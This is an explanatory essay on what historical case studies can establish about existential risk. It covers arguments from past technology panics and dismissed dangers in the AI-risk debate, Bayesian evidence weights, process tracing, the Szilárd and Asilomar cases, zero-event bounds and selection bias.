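# Using historical case studies to test existential-risk claims: what the method can and cannot establish

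## What people argue from past fears about technology

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. No catastrophe of that size has happened, so nobody can estimate how likely one is by counting past cases. People who argue about existential risks therefore turn to smaller episodes, mostly from the history of technology, in which someone warned of a harm that then did or did not occur. A warning is a public claim, made before anyone knows the outcome, that a technology or activity will or may cause a stated harm. A case study closely examines one historical episode to support or test a more general claim.

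Many supposed case studies in these debates are only brief mentions, often half a sentence long, and people use them to support opposite conclusions. Some recall that earlier generations feared coffee, trains, electricity and the year-2000 computer bug, and conclude that present fears are probably false as well. This is the argument from false alarms. Others recall that experts dismissed nuclear energy and the dangers of tobacco and leaded petrol, and conclude that present dismissals are probably wrong. This is the argument from failed dismissals. Most of the recent examples come from the debate over artificial intelligence, but neither argument is specific to it.

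### The argument from false alarms

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics, all of them wrong. He cites The New Republic, which wrote in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine. Other writers thought in the early 1970s that the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now holds 8 billion. He also lists peak oil, the energy crisis and a pundit's 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions.

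That forecast is an odd entry on a list of false alarms. A pandemic arrived within about a year and, by Lewis's own figure, killed 7 million people. Strictly, a false alarm is a warning of a danger that was not real. A warning of a real danger that somebody averted, or that did not strike, is a different case, and so is a forecast that got the danger right but the death toll too high.

Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, told a round table at the DealBook Summit that people had once thought trains, electricity and much else were "the end of the world". The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a16z's *Why AI will save the world* (2023) that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023) pointed out that many of the start-ups he invests in depend on AI, which is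 a reason to check his argument but not to reject it. Andreessen refers readers to Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old press clippings about technophobia and moral panics, for evidence. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whose endorsement appears on Pessimists Archive, wonders whether today's statements about human extinction will end up there too. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents a scholarly version of the argument, placing the fear of AI in a line of fears that goes back through nuclear energy to the steam engine.

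Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes. Lewis concedes that nuclear war was a real existential threat, the only one that technology has so far produced. This concession considerably weakens his argument, because the one serious item in his essay that matches the AI warnings in size is also the one he thinks was a real danger. The famines and oil shortages he discusses are much smaller than extinction.

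### The argument from failed dismissals

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and author of a leading AI textbook, likes the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilárd conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, prefer examples of harm. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) quotes their remark that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimised and ignored, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl.

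The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave an older, general form of the argument in his First Law. He wrote that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, the scientist is almost certainly right, and when the scientist says something is impossible, the scientist is very probably wrong. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), the blogger Scott Alexander half-jokingly applied the law to Russell himself, arguing that a distinguished scientist now says superintelligent AI is possible, so people had better listen.

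These examples mix two kinds of dismissal. Rutherford doubted that atomic energy could be harnessed, while the makers of leaded petrol denied that a product they already made was dangerous. Showing that experts were wrong to call a technology impossible does not support the claim that it is dangerous, since many technologies they wrongly called impossible turned out to be harmless or useful.

Leaded petrol is also an imperfect example of experts dismissing a danger, because experts disagreed about it and industry paid some of those who offered reassurance. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, scientists from Harvard, MIT, Yale and Potsdam repeatedly warned Charles Kettering and Thomas Midgley of General Motors about the poison before leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Someone could as easily use the episode to argue that expert warnings deserve belief.

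### Alexander's objection

Alexander later noticed that Russell's Rutherford story, which he had rather liked, has the same form as an argument he had lost patience with on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. That argument, from a social-media thread, was that people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe. He compared this to arguing that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a kind of fish. Put unkindly, the argument in Russell's story is that people were wrong to call nuclear reactions impossible, so they are wrong to call superintelligent AI impossible. Alexander could not see why this was any better than the coffee argument.

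He tries several ways of rescuing both arguments. One is to treat the single case as an existence proof, which shows only that judgements of this kind can be wrong. This refutes only people who claim absolute certainty, and few do. For example, someone who is confident of losing the lottery has no reason to become less confident on hearing that a stranger once won it.

The coffee case may be meant as a reminder of many past panics that the listener already half remembers. But there are also many dangers that people worried about too little, such as tobacco, lead in petrol, OxyContin and the tensions in Europe before 1914. Claims of impossibility have a similarly mixed record: some failed badly, while the people who ruled out perpetual motion were right. Alexander says that using the reminder properly would require establishing that moral panics are more common than ignored dangers, or that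 failed proofs of impossibility are more common than sound ones. He places that task somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle".

His last attempt treats the case as one small piece of evidence among many, just as having good tanks might be one piece of evidence that Russia will win a war. Its value depends on whether the person offering it went looking for it. He thinks even a fairly chosen case would add little to what people can learn by examining the danger directly.

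The objection succeeds against arguments from a single example. It is weaker than it looks against arguments from lists, because two arguments can have the same form but differ greatly in strength. If someone counted the cases and found nineteen panics for every ignored danger, the argument from false alarms would have some support, and the opposite argument from ignored dangers would not. Alexander's underlying complaint is that people on both sides argue without counting the cases.

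People in this debate also tend to object to arguments from history only when their opponents make them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, treat sceptics' arguments from history as a separate category and call them shaky. Yet they argue from history themselves when they answer sceptics who call some advance in AI impossible, replying that much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, study the dispute over whether AI will transform society, leaving aside whether it will do harm. They trace the disagreement more to rival views of how technology has changed in the past than to technical facts about AI.

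### Four claims that cases are supposed to test

Part of the confusion comes from the conclusions. People cite historical cases for at least four different claims:

1. A particular danger is real.
2. The people who give warnings are reliable.
3. Societies respond to dangers in time.
4. The probability of catastrophe is low.

Evidence for one of these claims may not bear on the others. The danger from leaded petrol was real and the scientists who warned of it were right, yet the last country to ban it did so only in 2021, nearly a century after it went on sale. Anyone who cites the case as a reason to believe warnings should also accept it as evidence that responses can be very slow. It is almost no evidence about extinction, because lead poisoned a great many children but never threatened the survival of the species. If repairs prevented the failures expected from the year-2000 bug, that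 case combines a real danger with a response that came in time.

Whether the people warning of a danger are reliable is a separate question from whether the danger is real. The reviewer in The Guardian answers Yudkowsky and Soares with a list of past fears, from Malthus to the year-2000 bug, and recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010 at the latest. He then grants that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who attributed the fear of AI to ignorance and compared it with weavers throwing their shoes into the looms. Russell replies that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky all raised concerns, and that nobody could plausibly call them unqualified. This is a fair reply to Etzioni,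 but both men are arguing about the people who worry, whose qualifications don't establish whether the machines are dangerous.

The claim that catastrophe is improbable causes the most trouble, because people easily confuse it with the claim that the fears were groundless. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 describes the usual reasoning: people said that television would end reading and that machines would put textile workers out of work, yet the world has survived and even thrived. That survival is some evidence that world-ending events are rare, though how much is a hard question. But the world can survive even when the feared harms occur, so its survival is no evidence that they didn't. Machines did put hand weavers out of work, for example. A danger can also be real without making catastrophe likely. Lewis believes that nuclear war is a danger, and it has not happened.

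### What a list of panics leaves out

Both arguments rely on an unstated base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs within a reference class. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to the present one to supply a frequency. To calculate a base rate for warnings, an analyst has to sort cases both by whether anyone gave a warning and by whether harm followed.

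| | Harm followed | No harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gave a warning | Leaded petrol | The Walkman |
| Nobody gave a warning | Thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects | The stapler, and most other inventions |

A collection of panics includes only cases from the top right-hand cell, where people feared a technology and no harm followed. Pessimists Archive makes this selection openly, since its stated purpose is to document technophobia and moral panics. Rational Optimist Society's *The only AI fear to take seriously*, a newsletter interview with the archive's founder, Louis Anslow, takes its examples of the Walkman, coffee and chess from the same cell. That cell includes false alarms as well as real dangers that people averted or escaped by luck.

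An invented example shows how much the missing cells matter. Suppose that people warned about 200 of 10,000 technologies, and 10 of the 200 did the harm in question. Of the 9,800 that nobody warned about, 20 did serious harm. Then 95 per cent of warnings came to nothing, and an archive of 190 clippings could document them all. Yet 5 per cent of the technologies with a warning did harm, compared with about 0.2 per cent of those without, so the technologies people warned about were about twenty-five times as likely to do harm. Now suppose that there had been 380 warnings and 190 had come true. Half of all warnings would have been right, but the archive of 190 failed warnings would look exactly the same.

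Arguments that cite dangers experts wrongly dismissed have the same flaw. A list that runs from tobacco to Chornobyl includes only dangers that proved real and leaves out those that experts correctly dismissed. Counting the correct dismissals would require a list of all dismissals, most of which nobody remembers because nothing happened.

### From an episode to a conclusion

Drawing a conclusion about a new risk from historical cases takes several steps. The analyst decides which claim the cases should test and picks the cases by some rule. For each case, the analyst finds out what people claimed at the time and judges whether they were right, correcting for hindsight. Before turning the cases into a frequency, the analyst has to allow for harms that didn't happen because people prevented them, and for catastrophes that would have left nobody to record them. The analyst then judges whether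 the new technology resembles the old ones closely enough for that frequency to apply. One reader who replied to Alexander at Astral Codex Ten addressed only this last step, saying that people who argue by analogy should at least use close analogies.

Guo's train example has an earlier problem, which is establishing what people claimed at the time. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for fear of a technological apocalypse in the early Industrial Revolution, from about the 1770s, and finds none. Benjamin Franklin watched the first balloons and saw at once that air power would change war, but he hoped it might persuade rulers to give up war. Railways did prompt warnings later. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the jolting and speed could injure the brain and drive passengers mad, and some by-laws put "insane persons" in a separate carriage. This is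 a good example of a false alarm, but the feared harm was madness, and nobody seems to have warned that trains would end the world.

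## What one case can show and what needs many

How much a single case proves depends on the claim being tested. The Victorian railway scare refutes the claim that doctors' warnings about new technology are always right, but it provides very little evidence about whether one such warning in twenty comes true or one in ten. Bayes' rule, the theorem for calculating how much evidence should change a belief, quantifies this difference.

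### How far one case moves a belief

The rule is easiest to use as a comparison of two rival hypotheses, H1 and H2, in the form of odds:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)]

The term on the left is the odds on H1 against H2 after seeing the evidence E. The first term on the right is the odds before seeing it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under H1 than under H2. If the ratio is 1, the evidence leaves the odds unchanged, however vivid the case is.

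The claim that warnings of technological harm never come true gives a true warning a probability of zero, so one true warning refutes it. But few people claim such certainty, as Alexander observed. It is more likely that one person thinks about 5 per cent of warnings come true and another thinks 10 per cent do. A warning drawn at random from all warnings is twice as likely to be true on the second view, so if it is true, even odds become 2 to 1 in favour of that view. If it came to nothing, it favours the first view by a ratio of only 95 to 90, or about 1.06. Someone who heard about one such failed warning every week could take months to change their mind.

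The same person's 5 per cent might rest on the equivalent of 100 past cases, five of which ended in harm. One more true warning would raise the estimate to 6 in 101, or 5.9 per cent, while one more failed warning would lower it to 5 in 101, or just under 5 per cent. Both figures assume that the new case was chosen without regard to its outcome. If someone searched for a case with a particular outcome, which was Alexander's worry, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, because the search would have succeeded whether the rate is 5 or 10 per cent.

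Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend measuring such ratios in decibels. The weight of a piece of evidence is ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The statistician I. J. Good thought that one decibel, the step from even odds to about 5 to 4, was the smallest change in belief that people can reliably quantify. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating about 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1, as decisive. The randomly drawn true warning has a weight of 3 decibels, and the failed one about a quarter of a decibel.

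### Four tests for evidence inside a case

Besides its outcome, a historical case includes letters, minutes, dates and recollections, which can be strong evidence about why things happened as they did. Political scientists call the close study of such evidence process tracing. Stephen Van Evera sorted the evidence into four kinds of test in 1997. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) classifies these tests by whether passing is necessary for accepting a hypothesis, sufficient for it, both or neither.

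Suppose the hypothesis is that a company hid the danger of its product. Evidence that the company had money at stake is a straw in the wind, because it fits innocence nearly as well as it fits the hypothesis. Whether the managers knew of the danger is a hoop test. They must have known for the hypothesis to be true, since nobody can hide what they don't know, but their knowledge doesn't prove it, because plenty of managers know of a danger and disclose it. An internal memo ordering staff to bury the results would be a smoking gun, but its absence proves little, because most people who hide things don't write memos about it. A complete and authentic record of the meeting at which the managers decided what to publish would be doubly decisive, since it would settle the question either way.

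Each test corresponds to a pattern of likelihoods. The numbers below are invented, but any numbers with the same pattern would work the same way.

| Test | Chance of passing if the hypothesis is true | Chance of passing if the rival is true | Likelihood ratio after a pass | Likelihood ratio after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 99% | 50% | 2 | 0.02 |
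| Smoking gun | 30% | 0.3% | 100 | 0.7 |
| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | 99 | 0.01 |

Fairfield and Charman think the four test names are unnecessary once the likelihoods are stated, because evidence differs by degree and the names encourage people to think in terms of pass and fail. They cite a published illustration of a smoking gun in which the evidence had a probability of 20 per cent if the hypothesis was true and 5 per cent if it was false. The ratio is 4, or about 6 decibels, which is noticeable but far from conclusive. Collier himself had warned against applying the categories rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum advised readers to combine them with the Bayesian tools.

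Their other advice matters more for arguments about historical warnings. A rival hypothesis has to specify what happened instead, because knowing only that the original hypothesis is false isn't enough to judge how probable the evidence would be. A suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence against the suspect if the only alternative culprit is a stranger, but weak evidence if the alternative is a bitter former spouse who could have planted the glove. With testimony, the evidence is that a particular source made a statement, and the analyst has to judge how probable that statement would be under each hypothesis, including those that give the source a reason to mislead. Two sources who tell the same story count for less than two independent sources if one may have learned it from the other.

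Fairfield and Charman admit that putting numbers on qualitative evidence is quite arbitrary. The method is most useful when two people disagree about a case, because it can show them which piece of evidence they disagree about.

### Szilárd and Asilomar

Katja Grace used two cases to test a fairly precise claim. She was working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and the claim was a reason for pessimism about such work. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, lists six features that seem to make efforts to prevent AI risks unpromising:

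- The danger is unlike earlier ones.
- Few eminent scientists worry about it.
- The prediction is complicated.
- The response is useful only if the prediction is right.
- People get little feedback on whether the response is working.
- They begin fifteen years or more before they expect the danger.

The argument is that very few successful efforts have had these features, so efforts that have them will probably fail. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), a page from the same project, replies that successes may be few either because such efforts tend to fail or because hardly anyone attempts them, and that only the first explanation would justify pessimism.

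A case has to pass two hoop tests to count against the pessimist. It must have the features, and it must have succeeded.

The Asilomar conference of February 1975 has a reputation as a success. Biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared creating new pathogens, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of the experiments. The conference ended the halt and drew up safety guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health then imposed on the researchers it funded.

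Grace found that the danger was fairly novel and hard to reason about, and that most of the precautions would have had little use without it. But the case lacks two of the other features. Many eminent scientists were worried, and three of the five organisers won Nobel prizes. The danger was also immediate. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that the participants spent little time on hazards more than about five years away because they were busy with experiments that were already possible.

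The second hoop is no easier to pass. The feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so the conference cannot have averted them. Grace thought the precautions would have helped somewhat if the dangers had been real, but she could not say how much. One precaution was to use a strain of bacteria weakened to keep it from surviving outside the laboratory, but the strain proved hardier than its makers believed.

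Leo Szilárd's attempts to limit the danger of nuclear weapons fit the description much better. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone had discovered fission and eleven years before the first bomb. For at least five years, most other physicists took little interest in the danger. AI Impacts calls the patent a reasonably good example of early action and thinks it plausible that Szilárd expected the weapons to be fifteen years away.

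According to MIRI's *New report: "Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons"* (2015), which summarises Grace's findings, several of Szilárd's predictions were right, including that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. His secret patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military, and it is unclear which he intended. He later persuaded many physicists to withhold sensitive results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and its publication led several powers to start weapons programmes. Grace concluded that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may have mattered little because the Germans fell far behind the Americans for unrelated reasons.

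The best-known part of the story is the letter that Szilárd and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. For the letter to have produced the American bomb, each link in a chain of causes must hold. The first link holds, because the letter led to an Advisory Committee on Uranium. The next seems to fail, because Grace found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme. This is a hoop test, which a 72-page study has room to apply and a half-sentence mention does not.

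Neither case refutes the pessimist, because Asilomar lacks some of the features and Szilárd's case has most of them but no clear success. The two cases don't support the pessimist much either. Even if Szilárd's case is counted as a plain failure, which is harsh, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, or less than half a decibel, because a failure has a probability of 100 per cent if such efforts never succeed and 90 per cent if one in ten succeeds.

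Asilomar is more informative about another claim, that scientists never voluntarily stop promising research. Grace found that every laboratory observed the halt, including those whose scientists disagreed with it. Companies also followed the later guidelines, which did not bind them. One case is enough to challenge the claim because it is absolute. As Grace puts it, the conference adds one data point on how often scientists would do the same, though that may be worth having when there are few others.

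Process tracing can also help to explain why the scientists stopped. They may have feared the organisms, or they may have feared outside regulation. Berg shelved one of his own experiments after another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, well before the general halt. This is more probable if he took the hazard seriously than if he only wanted to keep regulators away. But on the last night of the conference, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt anyone. His talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day, which fear of the organisms alone doesn't easily explain. A mixture of motives fits both pieces of evidence best. Anyone who hopes that scientists will restrain themselves again should therefore check whether they face a similar threat of liability or regulation.

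Even a perfect reconstruction of one case would not show how much of the result was due to chance. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), drawing lessons from the atomic bomb, warns that the development of a world-changing technology might not turn out the same way twice. He compares the history to a traveller's account of a nearby country, which can draw attention to dangers that nobody had considered. This modest use of a case study is probably the safest, because it doesn't require knowing how often an outcome occurs.

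### What a run of quiet cases rules out

Estimating a frequency takes many cases, but even a record with no catastrophes can set an upper limit on the risk. In surgery, for example, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that reporting a series of operations without a death does not mean the risk is zero. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

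If each case independently carries a probability p of catastrophe, the probability that n cases in a row pass without one is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5 per cent, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

If people feared thirty technologies and none led to catastrophe, the risk per technology could still be up to about 10 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 such cases. Thirty is a long list by the standards of this debate, but even if each technology had carried a 5 per cent risk, there would have been a 21 per cent chance that none of them led to catastrophe (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21).

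This does not make 10 per cent a good estimate of the risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new dye for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent. But the old dye caused serious reactions in only 0.15 per cent of patients, and nobody had reason to think the new one was twelve times worse. When they started from a prior belief centred on the old dye's record, the same data gave a 95 per cent chance that the risk was below 0.11 per cent, a sixteenth of the rule's bound.

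Treating the bound as a cautious estimate can also lead to understating a risk. The newborn daughter of one of the three was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Putting the upper bound on the test's false-positive rate into Bayes' rule gave her a 1.8 per cent chance of having the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3 per cent. Because the bound overstated the risk of a false positive, it understated the risk that she had the disorder, which was the one her parents cared about.

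People arguing over warnings about technology disagree largely because they start from different priors. Cases in which no catastrophe followed shift everyone's odds by the same factor. Compare a risk of 5 per cent per technology with a risk of 0.1 per cent. Thirty such cases have a probability of 21 per cent under the first and 97 per cent under the second, so they favour the lower figure by about 4.5 to 1. That is real evidence for the optimist, but it should not persuade anyone who began with good reasons to think the danger serious.

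### Where the bound breaks down

All these figures depend on three assumptions that are doubtful for historical cases: that the cases are independent, that each carries the same risk, and that counting events captures what matters about them.

Ten warnings of nuclear war during the Cold War are not ten independent trials, because they all involved the same two governments and the same weapons. If thirty cases fall into six families, and every case in a family has the same outcome, the analyst has only six independent trials, and the 95 per cent bound rises from 10 per cent to 39 per cent.

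Constant risk is even less plausible, since some technologies are far more powerful than others. Suppose that 27 of the thirty could not have caused a catastrophe, while the other three each carried a 30 per cent risk. There would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no catastrophe in any of the thirty (0.7^3 ≈ 0.34). The average risk would be 3 per cent, well within the bound, but the next powerful technology would be ten times as dangerous as that. Adding harmless inventions to the list lowers the bound without providing evidence about dangerous ones, so the bound applies to a new technology only if the earlier cases are similar enough to it. A count of cases without catastrophe also omits any catastrophe that would have left nobody to count it, a problem that affects even the reassuring bounds people derive from humanity's long survival of natural hazards.

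Even a correct estimate of how often events happen doesn't show how large they are. One person's height can't shift the average of a large group by much, but a few enormous wars account for a large share of all deaths in war. Statisticians call distributions like that of war deaths fat-tailed, and a record of ordinary length can easily lack the events that dominate the average.

Suppose, for illustration, that 99 wars in 100 kill 100,000 people each and the remaining one kills 100 million. The true average is then about 1.1 million deaths per war. A historian with a record of 50 wars has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no giant war at all. In that case the historian would put the average at 100,000, about eleven times too low, and could not detect the mistake from the record.

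In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied wars of the past 2,000 years. They fitted a curve to the death tolls of the largest wars, extended it beyond the largest on record to the limit set by the world's population, and calculated the average it implies. This average was considerably higher than the plain average of the recorded wars. Their result assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the largest recorded war, which no historical data can confirm, but the plain average rests on the stranger assumption that larger wars contribute nothing. Existential risk is the extreme form of this problem because the event that matters most is, by definition, missing from every record.

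### Why a warning that is usually wrong can deserve action

Even if the record shows that most warnings of some kind come to nothing, ignoring the next one may be a mistake. If a precaution costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the danger is real, it is worth taking on average when the probability of the danger is greater than C/L. For a precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss it avoids, that threshold is 1 per cent. If 95 per cent of similar warnings have been wrong, the remaining 5 per cent is still five times the threshold.

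Tornado warnings in the United States work on this principle. The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado follows, even if the storm could easily have produced one. According to an official evaluation by Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, the goal is for no more than 71 per cent of warnings to be false alarms. The service, whose job is to save lives, therefore meets its goal if tornadoes follow 29 warnings in 100. It did so in nine of the twelve years after 2010.

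A family deciding whether to go down to the basement faces an even smaller chance of being hit, because a tornado strikes only part of the area under warning. If it hits one house in a hundred there, the family's risk is about 0.3 per cent. Spending half an hour in the basement is still worthwhile if the inconvenience is less than about a 350th of what they stand to lose.

Reducing false alarms can mean missing more tornadoes. The service also aims to give warning of at least 72 per cent of tornadoes, measured by how much of each tornado's path its warnings cover, and it has missed its goal every year since 2011. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause of the decline, but they cite Brooks and Correia's *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018) for the likely explanation, that forecasters became more reluctant to issue warnings after the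 tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. Judged by false alarms alone, the forecasts improved slightly, but more tornadoes struck without warning and people had less time to take shelter.

Judging the scientists at Asilomar by the same arithmetic is fairer than judging them by the fact that their fears proved groundless. Grace points out that they didn't necessarily think the experiments were probably dangerous, and that a small chance of a very large disaster can justify precautions. They gave up a few kinds of research for some months.

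Critics of existential-risk arguments can fairly reply that L is only the loss a precaution would avoid, which may be much smaller than the whole loss. So even when the threat is human extinction, C/L may not be close enough to zero for almost any warning to justify almost any precaution. Grace imagines dangerous organisms escaping from laboratories about once a month, and safety rules that halve the rate. The rules would halve the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but if the first escape destroys civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month. C can also be large, because it includes the lost benefits of any technology the precaution delays and any new danger it creates. The formula therefore doesn't justify acting on every frightening story. Using it requires an estimate of what a particular precaution would achieve, and a list of past panics doesn't provide one.

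The threshold also determines how many past cases someone would need to dismiss a warning on the historical record alone, because the risk that the record can't rule out has to fall below C/L. Thirty truly comparable cases without a disaster are enough if the precaution costs more than a tenth of the loss it would avoid. If it costs a hundredth, the number is about 300, and if it costs a thousandth, about 3,000.

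## How the choice of cases shapes the answer

Those numbers assume that a case's outcome didn't affect whether anyone counted it. In arguments about technology it usually does, because people remember warnings that came true or now look silly, and draw their examples from those. Social scientists call this selection on the outcome. Barbara Geddes (1990) observed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* that most graduate students in political science learn that the practice is forbidden, but few remember why.

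### Labour repression and economic growth

Her simplest example concerns developing countries that grew fast between 1960 and 1982. Scholars who wanted to explain such growth usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, governments kept tight control over workers and unions, so the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They had plausible reasons, for instance that exporters needed cheap, disciplined workers and that foreign investors disliked strikes.

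The conclusion holds only if slow-growing countries repressed their workers less, which these scholars had assumed without checking. Geddes scored each country from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where unions were illegal, the government controlled them completely or violence against workers was very severe. She then widened the sample to nearly all developing countries with World Bank data, leaving out communist states, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars. In this wider sample the relationship disappeared, and slow-growing countries repressed workers just as often as fast-growing ones. Differences in repression accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in growth (R² = 0.07), and the slope was slightly negative.

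A sample can be skewed towards certain outcomes even if nobody looked at the outcomes when choosing it. When Geddes looked only at East Asian countries, repression seemed to account for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. But East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year, against 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing by region came close to choosing by growth. A study of only fears about consumer gadgets would have the same problem, because gadgets seldom do much harm.

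Geddes showed that the five countries scholars favoured as examples gave no reason to believe that repression affects growth. She did not claim to have shown that it has no effect, since a comparison of two variables leaves out the other influences on growth.

Selecting cases by their outcome can also hide a real effect. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, illustrate this with a dataset in which each extra point on a cause goes with 0.77 extra points on the outcome. Among only the cases with high outcomes, that figure falls to 0.18, because a case with little of the cause gets into the smaller sample only if something else raised its outcome. Suppose someone studies only disasters that killed thousands and asks whether ignoring a warning made them deadlier. Places that heeded a warning will appear in the sample only if something else went badly wrong, so heeding warnings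 will look less useful than it is.

### Which non-events to count

The obvious remedy is to add cases in which the outcome did not occur, but there are far too many of them. For example, neither the United States in 1900 nor Canada in 1890 had a social revolution, but studying them would teach us little about revolutions. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) proposes admitting a negative case only if the outcome was possible there.

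Geddes had already used roughly this method to test Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats help cause social revolutions. Skocpol had relied mainly on France, Russia and China, which all had revolutions. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries that had the other conditions Skocpol thought necessary, such as self-governing peasant villages. She found eight defeats in war that led to invasion or loss of territory. Only one, Bolivia's in 1935, was followed by a revolution within twenty years. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without such a defeat.

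The political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon objected that Geddes's result is compelling evidence against Skocpol only if a foreign threat has to be necessary or sufficient for revolution. It might instead make revolution more probable. A rough count from Geddes's cases supports the objection. Nine countries over about 165 years make some 74 twenty-year periods. A revolution followed one of the eight defeats (about 12 per cent), while the other 66 or so periods had two revolutions (about 3 per cent). Defeat may therefore have made revolution four times as likely, but this is very weak evidence because it depends on a single revolution, in Bolivia.

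The size of that ratio depends on how many uneventful periods the analyst counts. Similarly, the apparent value of warnings depends on how many harmless technologies the analyst counts. In the invented example of 10,000 technologies, those that people had warned about were twenty-five times as likely to do harm as the rest. But the rest included technologies, such as the stapler, that could not have done serious harm. If only 1,000 of the 9,800 technologies without a warning could have done serious harm, and the analyst counts only those, the 20 that did so make up 2 per cent of the group. The figure for technologies with a warning was 5 per cent, so the ratio falls from 25 to 2.5 even though the events are the same.

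An analyst applying Mahoney and Goertz's rule has to judge whether harm was possible by what informed people could have known at the time. Excluding every case in which harm turned out to be impossible would delete all the false alarms, and the analyst would find that warnings are never wrong. Judging by contemporary knowledge still excludes the stapler, but it keeps the Victorian railway scare in the sample because doctors could not yet rule out an injury to the brain.

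### Collections with opposite rules

Most collections of past warnings contain only one kind of outcome. Pessimists Archive gathers panics. An older example is *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, from the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), an advocacy group. Its list runs from the cranberry scare of 1959 through DDT, cyclamates and saccharin to Three Mile Island. ACSH tells readers that technology is making the world safer. That may be true, but ACSH could have compiled a list of unfounded scares just as easily if it were false.

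*Warnings* (2017), by the former White House counter-terrorism adviser Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, is about people whose correct warnings others ignored. They include an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008 and the people who warned about the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Clarke and Eddy look for features these cases share, combine them in a "Cassandra coefficient", and then turn to people giving warnings now, including Yudkowsky on AI.

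This repeats the labour-repression mistake unless people who give mistaken warnings lack those features. In a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, a professional stock picker questions whether they do in the case of Citigroup. The reviewer says thousands of similarly competent people are always warning that something is wrong with some company, and sees little difference between the warnings that prove right and the rest. When the reviewer applied the coefficient to Madoff, one of the book's successes, the warnings rated as a fairly low priority. The book gives little attention to warnings that proved wrong, such as the forecasts of mass famine in the 1970s.

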